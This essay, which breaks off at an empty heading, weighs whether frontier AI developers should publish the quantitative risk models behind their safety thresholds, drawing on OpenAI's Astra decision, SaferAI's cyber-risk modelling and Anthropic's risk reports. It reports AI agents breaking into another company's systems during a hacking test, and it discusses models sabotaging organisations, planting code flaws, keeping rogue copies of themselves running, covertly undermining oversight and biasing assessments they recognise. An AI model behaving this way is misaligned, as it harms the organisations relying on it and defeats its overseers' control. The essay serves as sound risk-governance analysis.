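# Should AI developers publish the quantitative risk models behind their safety thresholds?

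## Safety thresholds and the risk models behind them

Many frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety policies that state in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The policies deal mostly with severe harm: help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI that automates AI research. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, withhold release or stop development.

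Once a model reaches such a level, someone at the company has to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. That judgement depends on how likely and how severe they think the harm would be. They may have only a loose impression, or they may use a quantitative risk model, which is an explicit calculation of the probability of harm, or the expected harm, from assumptions about actors, capabilities and safeguards. (Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed.) The question is whether developers should publish these calculations and the estimates and assumptions behind them.

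### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 is the clearest case so far of a developer applying a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

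On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. This doubt led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A White House official confirmed that the company also planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads and the company's largest planned training run were still on hold. The threshold was not the only reason for the delay, because OpenAI was also reacting to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test.

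OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, with the stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing the threshold therefore delayed the release by some weeks and required a good deal of engineering, but the decision to release rested on a judgement about the remaining risk.

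Other policies vary in how strictly they bind their developers. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. One of those entries is out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay only if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic made the change partly because the very burdensome consequences of declaring a threshold crossed had given it an incentive not to do so.

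Laws tend to start from something easier to measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It treats general-purpose models trained with more than that as posing "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on their developers. Anyone with the training records can check such a figure, and a company can forecast it before training starts. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can therefore miss a small dangerous model and burden evaluators with large harmless ones. Compute thresholds are useful as a first filter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses legal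 compute thresholds to determine which models it covers, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

A risk threshold, or risk tolerance, is the most harm a decision-maker will accept, stated as likelihood and severity. Older industries have had such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. For AI, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They found no developer that had explicitly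 set such a tolerance.

Risk depends on more than a model's capabilities. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if one company sells to anybody and the other only to a few vetted customers, or if one model is released after defenders have patched their systems. A capability threshold accounts for these differences only if whoever set it considered them beforehand.

### Koessler's proposal

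*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, gives the most developed account of how risk models should inform safety thresholds. It proposes that a company first decide how much risk is tolerable. The company would then build risk models, which in this paper are maps of the pathways from an AI model's abilities to actual harm, probably covering only a few key scenarios at first. It would use these maps to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit, which becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that would keep risk below the limit. After that, the company would base its decisions mainly on tests for the capability and treat direct estimates of risk as one consideration among others.

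They argue against comparing estimated risk with the limit every time, as other industries do, because nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. There are few past incidents to count, and the worst outcomes are rare and sometimes unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might want to attack and with what resources. Capability tests have their own faults, but their results are much less uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum reached much the same view the following year, calling capability thresholds an effective compromise between compute and risk thresholds.

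On this account, risk thresholds give a company a reason to put a capability threshold in one place and not another. Without a risk threshold, a company might be strict about biology and lax about hacking without noticing, because the two sets of tests share no unit. Measuring both risks in deaths or dollars per year makes them comparable. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues also noticed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to catastrophe and seldom asked how likely that was. This can make a threshold needlessly strict if other obstacles would have stopped the attacker anyway.

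Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds have drawbacks. A threshold gives a company a motive to produce low risk estimates. It also requires someone to put a value on human lives and on caution, and regulators who have done so disagree. The yearly likelihood they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people varies between industries and countries by a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these value judgments whenever they release a model, but without stating them. Another difficulty is choosing a baseline. Where AI worsens an existing danger, it makes sense to limit the increase in risk, but the size of that increase depends on what counts as background risk. If each company includes its rivals' future models in the background, all of them can behave recklessly while each says that it added little.

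That reply seems right, and it has a consequence for publication that the paper leaves mostly unexplored. Under Koessler and colleagues' scheme, an outsider would see the capability threshold and the test results, but not the risk estimate used to set the threshold. They do want regulators to be able to demand the estimates and the reasoning behind them, but showing these to a regulator falls well short of publishing them.

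### What "sufficient" already assumes

As part of the evidence for OpenAI's claim about Astra, *Path to Astra* reports how often the model refused forbidden requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, against 59% for its predecessor. Other safeguards include classifiers that look for abuse and tighter rules for suspicious accounts. This evidence is useful, but no refusal rate, however high, is sufficient to judge whether the risk is low enough. That judgment requires estimates of how many people or groups would try to cause the harm, how many attempts each would make, how often an attempt would succeed, how much damage a success would do, and how much the safeguards reduce the attempts or their success.

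Written out, with *A* for the number of groups and *H* for the harm done by one success:

added expected harm per year = *A* × (*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀) × *H*

Here *n*₀ is the number of attempts each group makes in a year without the model, and *p*₀ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The values *n*₁ and *p*₁ are the same quantities when the group has access to the model with its safeguards. The bracket accounts for uplift, which is how much access to an AI model raises an actor's number of attempts, or chance of success, over a baseline without it. Safeguards push *n*₁ and *p*₁ back towards the baseline, and the risk they fail to remove is the residual risk.

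A developer that calls its safeguards sufficient is claiming that this product is below some limit, even if it has written down neither the product nor the limit.

A safety team can sometimes reasonably judge a risk small without a figure in mind for *A*, because the claim commits the team to an inequality, not to a precise value. If a model gives attackers no help at all, the bracket is zero and the number of attackers doesn't matter. Developers of weaker models could use that argument, and Anthropic's policy still allows that a case against sabotage by its own AI systems may at first rest heavily on what the systems cannot do. The argument doesn't work for a model above a capability threshold, because the threshold marks the point where the help becomes serious. The case then has to rest on beliefs about how large the other quantities are.

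Campos and colleagues, who work at or with the organisation SaferAI, make the related point that fixing any two of risk tolerance, model capability and strength of safeguards determines the third. A developer that releases a model of known ability behind known safeguards has therefore chosen a tolerance, whether or not it meant to. In their view, most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is. Working it out from the test scores and safeguards also requires the risk model's assumptions about attackers and damage.

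The companies' documents suggest that they do form such estimates in some form. OpenAI's framework commits it to evaluating the likelihood of severe harm in deployment, taking safeguards into account. Google DeepMind (2025) describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" and defines one of its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction by the additional expected harm that a model would cause. This wording doesn't show whether either company calculated its estimates numerically.

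### Five things a developer could publish

People who argue about "publishing the risk model" often mean different things by it. A developer could publish any of the following.

1. The verdict, meaning the bare conclusion that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's sentence about Astra is one. A verbal rating, which is a risk level given in words such as "very low" with no stated numerical range, tells a reader little more.
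2. The numerical estimate, as a probability or an amount of expected harm, preferably with a range.
3. The assumptions: the value given to each link in the chain and where it came from. Some values come from tests or crime records. Many come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists.
4. The full calculation with its code, so that a reader can change an input and run it again. In practice this often means a Monte Carlo simulation, which makes repeated random draws from each uncertain input to obtain the spread of the result.
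5. The decision rule that links estimate to action. It includes the risk threshold, and it also settles whether the company compares that threshold with its central estimate or with the pessimistic end of the range.

A company could publish any of these without the others. It could publish its decision rule years before it has an estimate to apply the rule to, or publish its assumptions about attackers and never multiply them together to get an estimate. OpenAI has in effect disclosed part of a decision rule for capabilities, since its conduct in August showed that it acts when it cannot rule out that a capability threshold has been reached. *Path to Astra* contains neither a decision rule for the risk that remains after safeguards nor an estimate of that risk.

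Anthropic's policy contains a test for whether a developer has published enough. The company now issues risk reports, which are periodic public assessments of the catastrophic risk from a developer's models and safeguards. It classes a report as "significantly redacted" if the cuts prevent someone who has read only the published text from judging whether the conclusions are right. Anthropic uses this test only to decide when its most capable models require outside review, but it works as a general standard. Publishing only a verdict or a single number fails the test because readers can't check whether it is right.

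One argument for publishing risk models is that outsiders can find mistakes only in reasoning they can see. A company that has announced its risk limit will also find it harder to change that limit after an inconvenient estimate. And most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are not the company's customers or shareholders, so they have some claim to know what risk it has accepted for them.

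One argument against publishing these models is that their inputs are so uncertain that a published figure can seem more precise than the evidence allows. If the figure decides whether a product ships, somebody will also want to push it down, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the calculation can lend the result "an added veneer of plausibility". Details of which steps stop attackers, and how often, might help an attacker. Some inputs are trade secrets, or belong to governments that will not release them.

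The objections apply to some of the five items more than others. Worries about helping attackers apply mainly to the assumptions and the code, while the objection about false precision applies to the estimate. A company can publish its decision rule without including attack details or an estimate, though it must then say how much harm it is prepared to accept.

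## How a quantitative risk model is built

One of the first systematic attempts at such a calculation came from SaferAI, a non-profit based in Paris, which published a general method and a trial of it in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out six steps for calculating the expected harm from a scenario. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks. SaferAI followed the example of nuclear engineers, who have calculated the chances of reactor accidents since a 1975 study called WASH-1400.

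The core of the model is the product from the previous section, which the researchers calculate once for a world without useful AI and again for attackers who have an AI model of a given ability. The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the work and uncertainty lie in finding the values to put into it.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them up

The first step is to decide which harms to model. Cyberattacks vary too much for a single calculation, so the researchers defined each scenario by its attacker, target and general method. They graded attackers from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, using a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. They took the targets from official US and British lists of critical sectors. After combining these categories, they favoured attacks that have been common in the past. They dropped duplicates, implausible pairings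 such as hobbyists attacking a power grid, and scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference.

The researchers worked with four cybersecurity experts to develop nine scenarios. These range from an amateur tricking a small business into paying a false invoice to a state stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer. In two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to show whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets than before.

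Because the researchers picked scenarios where they already expected AI to help, the share of the nine that shows an increase can't be read as the share of all cybercrime that AI makes worse. They also counted only economic damage, in dollars per year. This puts all nine scenarios on one scale but leaves out deaths, which they acknowledge an attack on infrastructure can cause.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage per success. For the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that lists 14 aims an attacker may pursue. They kept a stage only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail and no other stage covered it.

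One reason to split the estimate into parts is that AI can raise the damage in different ways that call for different responses. It might draw in criminals who could not have attacked before, or it might help existing criminals succeed more often. A single figure for total damage would not show which was happening. The researchers decided against mapping every route through a typical company's network because data at that level are sparse and no panel of experts could supply so many estimates. They used a cruder model in which each stage either succeeds or fails.

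### Estimating the baseline

The third step gives each factor a value for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The report on the cyber study shows this in full for one scenario, in which teams of about ten professional criminals launch ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Murray and colleagues arrived at the number of such teams as follows.

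The modelers began with an estimate of 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about a third of these are teams of the right size, and rounded to 200. They guessed that 40% of those teams target firms of the right size, which leaves 80. A published statistic suggested that 40% of those use the kind of extortion in the scenario, which leaves 32. Another suggested that 29% of those get in by the route the scenario assumes, which leaves about 10. More and less generous versions of the same assumptions gave a range from 1 to 40.

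They estimated the number of attempts per team in three ways. An estimate of how much work ten people can do gave 150 a year. Counts of successful attacks, scaled up using an assumed success rate, gave 350. A guess at how regularly a gang needs income to stay motivated gave 400. They trusted the first estimate most and chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

The model's inputs are guesses and are presented as guesses. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often hide their losses, and the available statistics define an "attack" in incompatible ways. One global count would imply that each criminal makes 160,000 attempts a year, presumably because it includes every scan or email. But anyone can see where each guess enters the model. Someone at a police agency who knows that a 40% estimate should be 70% can change it and recalculate the result, which nobody could do with a statement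 that the threat from ransomware gangs is "moderate".

An outside expert reviewed each baseline. Murray and colleagues point out that a reviewer who sees a finished number tends to stay close to it. Having several experts build the baseline independently would avoid this problem but cost more.

### Linking AI ability to the factors

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, the measures of what AI can do that modellers use to estimate what AI adds. These could be incident reports or records of how people use a model. The cyber study used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The researchers reviewed more than twenty and kept two that AI models had not yet mastered and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. These were Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

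They then tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks. Some of the matches are poor. For instance, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios depend on. But with benchmarks, the risk model can also be used for future AI models. Once experts have said what an AI model that solves the hardest task would mean for attackers, anyone can look up the estimated risk when such a model arrives.

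The fifth step is to get those judgements from experts. The researchers asked, in effect, how likely a given attacker would be to get through a given stage using an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their differences and then revise them in private. For each question, the experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two.

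Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, each with five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. SaferAI estimated that this one scenario required about $10,000 and eight weeks.

For the other eight, the researchers used language models instead of experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had it answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

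Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers differed much more and were up to 70% lower. At the end of the calculation, the increase in total damage implied by the human experts' answers could be more than ten times the one implied by the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated that attackers would get less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although its instructions said that this AI could solve all the easier ones too.

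The human experts' estimates were not necessarily right either. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Experts should have reported wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but the correlation between range and distance varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Choosing between human experts and language models can change the answer by a factor of ten, and nobody yet knows which gives better estimates. A developer that used language models for this step would have to say so for its figure to be informative.

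### Combining the estimates

The last step combines everything in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. In the cyber models, arrows run from the benchmark scores at the top down to the factors, so setting a score changes the probabilities in every box below it.

For the stages of an attack, the network uses a standard rule of probability. If *B* is the benchmark score and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the stages, then

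P(attack succeeds) = P(*s*₁ | *B*) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *B*) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁, *B*)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance that an attacker who has passed stage one also passes stage two. The expert's estimate for stage two should account for the fact that these attackers are likely to be more skilled than average or to have found a weaker victim. Each term mentions only the stage before it, because an attacker who has passed that stage must also have passed all the earlier ones.

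The experts gave ranges, so the researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For each draw, the computer picks an expert at random, samples a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per draw keeps a pessimist's answers together, because mixing experts would let their differences cancel out.

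The shape of the distributions makes a real difference. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the study used a distribution whose average is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the most likely number of gangs is 10, but it could be as low as 1 or as high as 60. The average is then about 17. If another estimator also thinks 10 most likely but gives a range from 5 to 15, the average is 10. Expected damage depends on the average, so the second estimator's figure is some 40% lower even though the two agree on the likeliest number.

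### What the cyber models found

The study compared a baseline with two other settings. One was the best AI available in October 2025, when leading systems completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues give the results mainly as multiples of the baseline damage.

With late-2025 AI, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur invoice fraud showed the largest proportional increase. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI already helps write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that had mastered both benchmarks. They were also more uncertain, as expected when experts judge systems that nobody has seen.

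Expected damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. A real fall would be odd, because skilled attackers are free to ignore an extra tool. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. In the language model's reasoning, the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The model also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, even ones, which lowers the average, as in the example of the gangs. At least part of the fall is therefore an artefact of the method. Individual factors fell in the same way in other scenarios, where increases in other factors usually outweighed them, so some of the seven increases in expected damage may be too small.

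The study also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. When a model multiplies its factors, the fair way to compare them is by the logarithms of their increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, damage would rise eightfold, and the number of attackers would account for one third of the rise. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the most important, partly because, in the language model's reasoning, more attacks bring more attention from the police.

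Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps most, are more useful for now. This seems right, though even the comparisons between scenarios rest mostly on estimates from one language model. The late-2025 setting is also more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

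A more basic gap is that the study estimates the risk before safeguards, whereas a developer's decision about whether to release a model depends on the residual risk. The study assumed that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either because they can get round its safeguards or because they run a modified copy of a model whose weights are public. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but that would be hard to estimate. Astra's refusal rate, for instance, couldn't be used directly, because a determined attacker who meets a refusal can try again.

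The researchers also held defences fixed, assuming that companies do not patch faster or buy better protection as attacks increase. They justified this by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI sooner than defenders do. That may be true for a year or two, but it is a weak basis for estimates about much more capable AI.

### One broad question or many narrow ones

Murray and colleagues describe a simpler scheme by Wisakanto and others, which multiplies only three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. The scheme expresses its estimates in broad probability bands, so estimators don't have to choose between 2% and 3%.

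Some researchers have moved further towards a single question for biological risk, because there are so few attacks to learn from. In 2025, Righetti published estimates of this kind, both alone and with Halstead. The estimates assume an experiment found that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. The researchers then estimate how much likelier that would make an epidemic started by a lone terrorist. This single judgement covers the whole path from laboratory skill to epidemic, whereas the SaferAI method would require a separate estimate for each stage.

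History provides a partial check on such figures, since years without an attack limit how likely attacks can have been, but the limit is loose. If an event had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 4% chance of thirty years in a row without one. Thirty years without an attack can therefore rule out a yearly risk of 30% but can barely distinguish 1% from 0.01%, a difference that matters enormously for a catastrophe.

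In 2026 Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, told the SaferAI authors that he suspected broad questions would give them better estimates. They would show experts an AI model, tell them everything known about what it can do, and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. Benchmark scores carry only a little of that information. He favoured having experts explain their answers, with explicit calculations if they liked, because this helps anyone who wants to audit them, but he doubted that people learned much from the multiplication itself. He thought the calculation contributes far more to the estimate in nuclear safety than it can in cybersecurity.

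His main objection was that the chain of factors leaves out how they affect one another. If an attack becomes very profitable, the number of attackers may rise sharply. If companies lose too much money, they will spend more on defence, and the easiest victims will run out. Governments may step in once the damage is clearly rising. Defenders can also use AI to find their own flaws first, although that may backfire if they can't install the fixes fast enough. Any of these could change the total by more than all the careful work on individual stages, and an expert asked about the total can at least take them into account.

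SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrower questions were easier to reason about. They cited a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which points to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting up a question gave better answers. They conceded that those studies are old and concern other subjects, and that recombining the answers might lose whatever the splitting had gained. They could represent some of the missing links statistically, but they would then have to ask experts for more numbers, which the experts might estimate badly. They also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which a single total doesn't show.

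The sharpest disagreement was over consensus. The SaferAI authors had favoured narrow questions partly because experts agree on them more readily. Roger thought this was a bad reason, because if experts agree about every stage but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the stages fit together, and a calculation designed by the organisers hides that uncertainty. The SaferAI authors answered that experts facing a broad question often have different scenarios in mind, so some of their disagreement is only misunderstanding. But they admitted that averaging over many people's different scenarios might be good, and that they had no counterargument and had not tested it.

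Roger seems to be right about accuracy for now, at least in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. But an expert's total is nearly impossible for an outsider to examine. If one specialist says $1 billion and another says $20 billion, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about the number of criminals, the strength of defences or the meaning of the question. With a chain of estimates, the reader can find the exact number in dispute, which is a major advantage in a published risk model.

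There is little reason to choose between calculating total damage and asking experts to estimate it directly. The nine experts in the ransomware study were already answering 50 questions per round, so a 51st about total damage would have added almost nothing to the cost. Expert totals far above the calculated figure would be good evidence that the calculation had left out something important. SaferAI said it would like to use both methods and check one against the other, but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Those constraints would be a weaker reason for a frontier AI developer to skip the check.

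### What remains unsettled

Some of the same researchers returned to these problems with a wider group in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper found no agreement on which kind of diagram or calculation suits which risk, or on what the state of the art is, although the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks developers to use it. When two groups model the same danger in different ways, their results are hard to compare.

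Coverage is the problem that matters most for safety thresholds. Any risk model leaves out some scenarios, and nobody has an objective test for whether it includes enough. Workshop participants thought that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds. A lower bound can show that the risk exceeds a company's threshold, but it can't show that the risk is below it, because the omitted scenarios could make up the difference. A developer that publishes a reassuringly low figure should therefore have to say what the figure omits.

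Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to rise together: a model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the next. If the experts have underestimated AI at one stage, they have probably done so at others, and a calculation that ignores this will underestimate how likely very bad outcomes are. Correcting for it takes many more estimates, because each pair of inputs needs its own, and five inputs form ten pairs while ten inputs form 45. Participants saw this as a reason to keep risk models small. More generally, they doubted that extra detail is worth having when the data are poor, since it can make a result look accurate while leaving it dependent on badly grounded assumptions.

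Roger's objection about feedback also came up here. Most risk models describe a typical attack against a fixed defence at one point in time. Modellers could include how attackers and defenders react to each other, but they would again have to guess many more numbers. They could instead keep the models simple and replace them often, though participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

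The baseline is also getting harder to measure. The cyber study could use records from years when few criminals relied on AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, there will be no recent data on what attackers can do without it. Estimates of uplift may then have to come from controlled trials, in which some volunteers get the AI model and others don't. Such trials can test a single step in the chain, but nobody can run a trial of a state intelligence agency attacking a defence contractor. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing trial results with the risk model's estimates before using those results as inputs to the risk model.

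Insurers can compare their flood models with records of floods, but no one can check an AI risk model's final figure this way because the catastrophes it describes have not happened. Modellers can only partly test it, by varying each input to see whether the conclusion holds and by checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model that passes these tests is stable but may still be wrong.

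Opinion was divided on using language models as experts. They are cheap and quick, and few people understand both AI and, say, virology. But using them is circular, because they help estimate the danger of the same kind of system as themselves. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable systems may recognise when they are taking part in an assessment, which could bias their answers. It would also be awkward for a company to support its published risk estimate with its own model's assessment that the model is safe.

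Participants came closest to agreement on the idea that the field should build several risk models of the same danger. If models with different assumptions produce similar estimates, those estimates deserve more trust. If the estimates differ, comparing the models shows which assumption matters. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a large factor even though the same safeguard reduces the damage most in both. That would be enough for a company to choose between safeguards, but a company that has to show its risk is below a fixed limit would need cautious, upper-end estimates.

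Whichever approach a developer takes, its estimate will go out of date. Workshop participants did not settle how often to revise an estimate, but they generally favoured doing so when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed schedule. To make such revisions workable, Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of every assumption, with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it.

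## What developers publish today

Anthropic publishes more than its rivals about how it judges residual risk. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under its current policy, and a 186-page edition followed in August. Both contain many numbers, mostly test scores and counts. Of the five items a developer could publish, Anthropic provides a verdict on every danger it covers and much of the reasoning in words. It gives a numerical estimate for one danger and outlines a calculation, without values, for another. It has not said how much residual risk would be too much.

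### Verbal ratings

In February, Anthropic rated four risks. It gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that its models would sabotage an organisation that relies on them and to the risk that they would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from AI that automates research and development "very low". It rated new kinds of chemical or biological weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

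Readers can't turn these phrases into probabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The risk can therefore rise without the rating changing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its model Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could mean that the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold.

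A rating in words can also cover both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from everyone else's and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The first risk can be tiny while the second is alarming, which is the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues raised. In February, Anthropic wrote that its ratings for sabotage and automated research described both risks. One rating can fit both if both are tiny, but with numbers the company would have had to give two estimates, which readers could have compared.

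The reasoning behind the sabotage rating is easier to inspect. Anthropic described eight pathways by which sabotage could lead towards catastrophe, such as a model planting flaws in code for later models to exploit. For each pathway, it said how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest step would be, then graded the reasons for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak. The reassurance looks weakest for the pathway in which a model keeps a rogue copy of itself running inside the company, where the summary table lists one moderate reason and one weak one. Readers can use the grades to find weak spots, but the table has no rule for combining them, so two people who accept every grade could still disagree about whether the total risk is very low.

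The decision rule is missing too. Anthropic concluded in February that risks were low and that, given this, its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but its summary does not give any rating that would have failed the test.

### The August formula

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a quantitative risk model. It covers much the same danger as the sabotage section of the February edition, but Anthropic now calls this danger misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic defines misalignment roughly as any computation in a model that could affect the output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The quantity of interest is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent.

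Anthropic divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is misalignment the company already has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow conditions that testing could miss. Anthropic counts the unknown types only if they are severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways.

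In simplified notation, the formula is

expected harm = *P*₁*H*₁*U*₁ + *P*₂*H*₂*U*₂ + *P*₃*H*₃*U*₃ + *R*ₒ + *R*ₑ

where *P* is the probability that a type of misalignment occurs, *H* is the expected harm if it does, and *U* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 stand for known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. *R*ₒ is the harm that arrives by routes other than the eight pathways, and *R*ₑ is the harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose.

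Anthropic then rates the factors in words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability (*P*) | Harm if it occurs (*H*) | Will safeguards prevent the harm? (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (joint rating with harm) | Low (joint rating with probability) | Likely |

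It also rates the risk from engineered misalignment low, and argues that its eight pathways cover enough of the danger.

No one can compute the sum from this. For the pervasive type, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another 0.1%. If both assume that safeguards would stop 60% of the harm, the first gets 2% of *H*₂ and the second gets 0.04%. Both readings are consistent with the report, but the results differ by a factor of fifty, and each reader still has to guess a value for *H*₂.

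Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition, and doubts that it helps when nobody can measure the factors. But it does show which disagreements matter. For example, he rejects the "somewhat likely" in the middle row because misalignment that has gone undetected is unlikely to have been mitigated. If he is right and safeguards would stop none of the harm, *U*₂ would rise from 40% to 100%, and the whole term would grow two and a half times. That is small compared with the fiftyfold disagreement about *P*₂ that "very unlikely" allows, so a critic would do better to question *P*₂.

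The factors also depend on each other. Much of the argument relies on a separate claim that the models have little ability to undermine oversight covertly, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Several probabilities and several unmitigated fractions would then rise together. If Anthropic had used numbers, it could have calculated the sum both with the claim true and with it false, and published both results. From the verbal version, readers can learn that the risk would be higher if the claim were false, but not by how much.

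### Why the misalignment rating rose

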